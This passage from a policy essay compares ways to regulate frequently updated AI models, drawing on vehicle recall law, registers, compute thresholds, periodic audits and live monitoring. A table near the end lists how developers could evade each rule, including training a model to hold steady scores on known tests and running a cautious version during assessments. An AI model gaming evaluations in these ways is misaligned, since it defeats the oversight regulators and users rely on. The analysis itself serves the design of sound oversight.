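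Listing the affected versions requires a full log of the weights, prompts and filters in service. Finding the affected users means searching private conversations, so it may be better to warn everyone who used M during those weeks. M's developer doesn't know the customers of the businesses that built on M. NHTSA's rule for car parts offers a partial solution. The maker of a defective part must name every manufacturer that bought it. M's developer could similarly list the businesses whose software had called the affected weights, and those businesses would pass the warning on to their customers.

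Waymo didn't have to notify any owners, because it owns all the cars. The developer of a hosted model can also replace the weights for everybody at once, but past users may still need a notice, because an answer can do harm after the model that gave it has been replaced. A user may have kept a note of the wrong dose, or a programmer may have built M's faulty code into a product. For a chatbot, notifying past users could prevent more injuries than repairing the model.

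Completion reports would be almost meaningless, since they would show 100% within a day or so. Proving that the repair works takes more effort. Testers need about 6,000 relevant answers with no dangerous doses to be 95% confident that such doses now occur in fewer than 1 in 2,000 answers. They need about 150,000 such answers to show with the same confidence that the rate is back below 1 in 50,000. They should also check the model's answers on other subjects for side effects of the repair.

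The developer could avoid all this by quietly restoring the old weights on 8 January. New users would be just as safe, but nobody outside the company would learn that the defect had existed, when it began or how many people it had reached. Users who had kept an answer recommending a dangerous dose would get no warning, and the injured user might think the answer was a one-off mistake. OpenAI explained why it withdrew the GPT-4o update, but mainly because it chose to. Product liability law gives a developer good reason to fix a known fault, but much less reason to publicize it.

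Waymo could also have chosen not to report, since it had completed its repair before it filed. NHTSA's reporting rules cover products that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", and a company might argue that its own robotaxis never leave its control. Waymo files reports anyway and describes its recent recalls as voluntary. The developer of a hosted model would have an even better argument, because the weights stay in its data centres. Legislators therefore couldn't simply copy NHTSA's wording.

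### Weights that people have downloaded

A hash identifies the defective version of an open-weight model, but finding the people who have the file is practically impossible. A website that hosts the weights may count downloads, but it can't track the copies people make afterwards. People have rounded or fine-tuned the weights in many of these copies, which no longer match the hash but may still have the defect.

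The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own file, publish a repaired one and ask people to switch, but it can't update the copies they have already downloaded. Tesla could send its repair straight to customers' cars and still hadn't recorded it for every car after two years. People who want the defect, perhaps because it makes the model comply with harmful requests, will keep the old file. When the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate.

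The AI Act defines a recall as a measure that aims at the return or disabling of a system, so a public request to delete an open-weight model might count as one even if hardly anyone complied. A regulator could achieve more by asking cloud companies to stop offering the model, since many businesses use open-weight models through them. That would protect ordinary users, but determined ones would still have a working copy. Testing before publication therefore matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a recall can correct so little afterwards.

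### Whether regulators could cope

One objection is that AI developers release fixes constantly. If a regulator received a recall notice for each of Cursor's updates, it would soon stop reading the notices.

Vehicle regulators have avoided this by requiring notices only for safety defects. Waymo filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026, including one, acknowledged in NHTSA (2026), over cars that could drive into standing water. Waymo's school-bus report mentions a "normal software release cadence", so the company evidently also makes routine releases that it doesn't report as recalls.

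NHTSA also drops cases over minor problems. It investigated nearly 2.6 million Teslas with a feature that moves the parked car by remote control, and found about 100 crashes but no injuries or deaths. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case in April 2026. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026) reports that Tesla had sent out six updates by then.

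The evidence from cars suggests that makers are more likely to file too few notices than too many. The maker is usually the first to decide whether an update repairs a safety defect, and NHTSA had to question Tesla about unreported updates in 2021 and 2024. Investigations also take up far more of the agency's time than reading forms, and the one into Autosteer took almost 28 months to produce a recall.

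The boundary would be harder to draw for AI models. Most vehicle defects matter because they can cause a crash, while a chatbot can do harm through medical advice, insecure code or flattery. A developer may also try to make its model a little safer in every update. A duty to report every safety improvement would swamp a regulator, but a duty to report only known defects that could seriously injure someone probably wouldn't, especially if developers could record smaller repairs in a log, with their reasons for not reporting them, as the FDA requires. The regulator would then need to check the log only when it suspected that a developer had logged a repair it should have reported.

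## Proposals for what duties should attach to

Besides a log of safety repairs, legislators, auditors and academics have proposed many other duties that don't depend on a release date. These would attach to every version of a model, to large changes, to fixed dates, to the service as people use it, or to the company. California's SB 53 already combines several of these approaches. It requires a report on each new or substantially modified model, and the largest developers must also review their safety framework every year and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Illinois, like California and New York, now has a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

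### A register of versions

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of the most advanced models. A developer would tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, how many weights the model has, which tests it had run and what it knew about the risks. The developer wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they don't check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. If the government suspended a registration, customers would have to stop using the model. Their software might check the register with every request.

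Hadfield's register would list models but not their updates, and only the government could read the details. But a public register could use the same method for every version. If M's developer had needed a new entry before moving the alias on 20 June, the recruiting vendor's software would have found an unfamiliar version at its next request, so the developer could not have made the update silently.

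*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) proposes that each update come with a log of changes and their expected effects, a package of test results, and a way to return to the previous version. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where developers would deposit their original models. If a customer's modified version discriminated, testers could put the same questions to the original to see whether it had the same fault. A developer that hadn't deposited its model would have to prove that the original was sound, though Hacker and Holweg accept that this rule would require new legislation.

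One objection to a register is the number of entries. At one update every five hours, Cursor would file about 1,750 a year. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says it makes little sense to require significant disclosures for every minor tweak. A supporter of registers could reply that most entries needn't be significant disclosures, since software can record a hash, a date and the results of a standard test without anybody writing a report. That answers the objection about workload, but a register still shows only that a model has changed, and someone has to find out whether the change did any harm.

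### Changes above a threshold

Another approach is to require an assessment only after a large change. Regulators often measure the size of a change by computing power. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives three reasons: training compute is strongly correlated with ability, it is fairly easy to measure and verify, and a high threshold exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when progress came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could see who was building what and roughly predict the result. That advantage shrinks as developers find other ways to improve their models.

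One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, but its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that month. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a developer should count failed training runs and the compute it used to generate training data. If a model learns while people use it, all the compute that runs it might count as training, so any popular model would eventually cross the threshold.

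Hacker and Holweg would keep the EU's one-third compute rule but add "consequence scanning", a structured check of who a change could harm and how. A company that modifies someone else's model would become a provider if it crossed the compute threshold or if the scan found a major new risk. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would usually be harmless, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might not be, even though neither requires training. Fine-tuning on data known to be seriously biased would also make the company a provider, however little compute it used.

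Hacker and Holweg also want to reduce the duties that follow a substantial change. A company that made one would have to assess the risks before release, but wouldn't take on every duty of a new provider. After a minor change, it would only need to keep its own analysis and documentation. Even this is a burden for small firms, so they suggest a shorter procedure with templates. A harder problem is that the company does the scanning itself and has an incentive to find nothing.

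CERRE wants to leave less to the company's judgement. It recommends that the European Commission's AI Office publish general criteria for substantial modifications, a typology of the parts of a system that can change, and lists of changes that normally do or don't qualify. EU guidance on software in medical devices already gives examples of both kinds and a flowchart. CERRE also wants engineers to be able to use the AI Office's guidance, since they make the changes. Lists go out of date, and a change listed as not normally qualifying can still do harm in an unusual system, so CERRE would make the lists indicative and leave room for judgement in individual cases.

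*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) sorts changes partly by whether the developer planned them. A developer can declare the scope and timing of scheduled retraining in advance, as in the FDA's change control plans. An emergency response to sudden drift has no such plan and may need independent validation. The distinction is useful for regulators because it doesn't depend on the size of the change.

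A threshold could also be based on the model's behaviour. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend automatically downgrading certificates after a material change, but report no consensus yet on what counts as material. If the law leaves this open, the developer decides. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe the result under SB 53, which lets large developers write their own criteria. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January and fine-tunes it every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company owes no disclosure if it has classed each day's change as immaterial.

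### Fixed dates

A calendar-based rule avoids that argument because the duty falls due whether or not anything has changed. It works best for things that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues propose examining a company's governance, security and safety culture once or twice a year.

Kwon and Casper describe quarterly reports on a model that changes daily as "periodic snapshots of moving targets". The reports required in California and New York also contain only summaries, so officials can't check the company's conclusions against its test results. Requiring the underlying data would solve that problem. Shorter intervals would keep reports closer to the current model, but at some point an interval rule becomes as expensive as a rule for every version. SB 53 instead loosens the interval rule by letting a large developer specify a different reasonable schedule.

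### Monitoring the model in use

*Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes measuring compliance continuously during live use. An audit can't cover requests that nobody has thought of yet, so a model that passed may later break the rules without any change to its code or settings. In this proposal, several judges score the system's output against legal requirements such as transparency, and no person needs to intervene if their scores are close.

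Judges can agree and still be wrong, especially if they are AI models with similar training. Having people check a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree would be a sensible precaution. Monitoring is also slow to find rare faults. If one in 10,000 relevant answers is dangerous and monitoring covers 1,000 a day, it takes about 30 days to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

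Continual learning strengthens the case for monitoring, because an assessment before release can't detect problems that later training introduces. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour if malicious users poison its training data or new training accidentally erases its safety training.

Continuous monitoring requires someone to read what people write to the model, and Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring individual users this way could seriously invade their privacy. Inspectors could avoid this by sending their own test questions through ordinary accounts, but they would learn less. Hadfield points out that an outsider who tests a model this way can't tell how often real users ask such questions, which filters shaped the answer, or whether the developer has since changed the model.

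### The company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach duties to companies, so the law would not depend on which model is new. In their illustrative wording, a law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that an online model is much more like a bank's financial product than like a medicine. Drug law regulates products because a medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does afterwards. The law regulates many banks as companies because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

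A covered developer would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This duty would apply whether the developer called the decision a new model, an update or a new training method. Someone would still have to judge which decisions were major. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that abilities and risks would remain difficult to measure, but disputes would at least concern how dangerous a change is rather than what to call it.

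A developer might try to avoid a rule for the biggest spenders by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat closely linked companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be easy to notice. The rule would also miss small companies if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem, and argue only that the largest developers would still need special rules.

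The campaign group ARI objects to laws that let companies set their own standards. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. One remedy, proposed by Brundage and colleagues, is for independent experts to audit whole companies, with access to confidential information. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain business from such audits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the most thorough kind of audit, which could rule out serious deception by the company, isn't feasible yet.

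Legislators have taken up parts of this approach. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House in July 2026, would also vary its duties with the size of the developer. Those duties include independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that the bill, the Assure Act, would also extend California's rules to the development of models.

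A proposal in Lawfare would place every frontier developer under a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would have the force of law. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body. To guard against this, the proposal would have a government supervisor and the federal courts hear appeals, and would design the body's governance to limit the companies' influence.

Other politicians still focus on release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government stop unsafe models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* states that the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases, using criteria it hasn't specified. If a model changes every day, a power to block releases also needs a rule about which updates require permission.

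### When users change the model

Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning could weaken rules about companies as well as those about models. Today the developer understands and controls a model, so it makes sense to regulate the developer. If each person's use retrains a separate copy, control passes to users who know much less, and the developer's conduct before release explains less of what a particular copy does. A regulator could examine individual copies or restrict how developers let their models change.

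A rule that required assessing every version would be unworkable, because if a million users each had a copy that changed daily, it would require 365 million assessments a year. Sampling is more promising. If one copy in 1,000 had become dangerous, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous copy. A company-based rule could require the developer to draw that sample if all the copies were on its own computers. If the copies were on users' computers, neither the developer nor the regulator could easily reach them, and Wilf-Townsend's objection would be much harder to answer.

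Restricting how models may change would be hard, though it sounds simpler, because nobody can yet guarantee how further training will affect behaviour, a problem Pacchiardi and colleagues identified. For instance, a developer could prevent changes to the filters around a model but couldn't promise that a user's copy would continue to behave well.

### A year of daily updates

Suppose a developer updates one shared model every day for a year. A full assessment lasts ten days and takes 40 person-days of work. Testers examine a copy of the model made on the day the assessment starts, and they always detect a harmful change. Under the cumulative rule, the developer must start an assessment when the model's behaviour differs by 0.5 from that of the last version assessed, on a scale like that of Pacchiardi and colleagues. Each update changes the model's behaviour by 0.01. All these figures are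 invented.

| Rule | Assessments in a year | Days of testers' work | Longest time a harmful change goes unassessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every version, before release | 365 | 14,600 | None |
| Every version, after release | 365 | 14,600 | 10 days |
| Every 91 days | 4 | 160 | 100 days |
| Cumulative change, if all updates push the same way | 7 | 280 | 59 days |
| Cumulative change, if updates cancel out | 0 | 0 | No limit |
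| Cumulative change or 91 days since the last assessment, whichever comes first | 4 to 7 | 160 to 280 | 100 days |

The worst case under the quarterly rule is a harmful update that goes live the day after testers copy the model. Testers make their next copy 90 days later and get the results ten days after that. Under the cumulative rule, they would make the next copy after 49 days and get the results ten days later.

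Assessing every version would take about 66 full-time testers. If they had to finish before release, each update would reach users ten days late. This delay would undermine a method like Cursor's, which depends on feedback about the version it is about to adjust.

The cumulative rule responds fastest to a sudden change. If one update moves the model by 0.5, the assessment starts the same day. But the rule can miss a small change with serious effects. An update might make the model's advice about one medicine dangerous while hardly affecting its overall score, and if later updates cancelled each other out, no assessment would ever be due. Adding a maximum interval between assessments fixes this with little extra burden.

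Developers could also game each rule:

| Duty attaches to | How a developer could avoid it | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Every version | Make the change in the prompt, filters or routing and keep the version number | Defining a version as everything that affects the answers |
| Compute or risk | Leave some compute out of the total, or find no risk in its own scan | Fixed counting rules and outside checks on a sample of scans |
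| Behaviour | Train the model to keep its scores steady on known questions | Secret questions that change regularly |
| Fixed dates | Run a cautious version during the assessment | Testing versions from random past dates, which requires the developer to keep old weights |
| Live use | Leave some customers' conversations out of the logs | Test requests from ordinary accounts |
| The company | Spread spending over several firms | Counting linked firms together |

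Most of these rules work better together. A developer could be required to register every version automatically, with the results of a short standard test, and to carry out a full assessment after a large change or after 91 days. An alarm from live monitoring could bring that assessment forward. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix of periodic audits, reviews after major events and continuous automated checks. All these duties would apply to the company, so renaming a product would not affect them.

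Under the 91-day rule alone, Model M's December replacement would not have been assessed until after the user was injured. If the first assessment began at launch on 1 March 2026, the fifth would be the first to cover the replacement, and it would begin on 28 February 2027, 54 days after the injury. A newly trained model would almost certainly differ from the old one by more than 0.5, so the cumulative rule would have required an assessment starting on 20 December. The results would have been available on 30 December, six days before the injury.

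The customer that fine-tuned M to rank job applicants would still be exempt if the duties covered only the largest developers. Hacker and Holweg's consequence scan would apply to the customer, because they propose duties for companies of any size that modify someone else's model.
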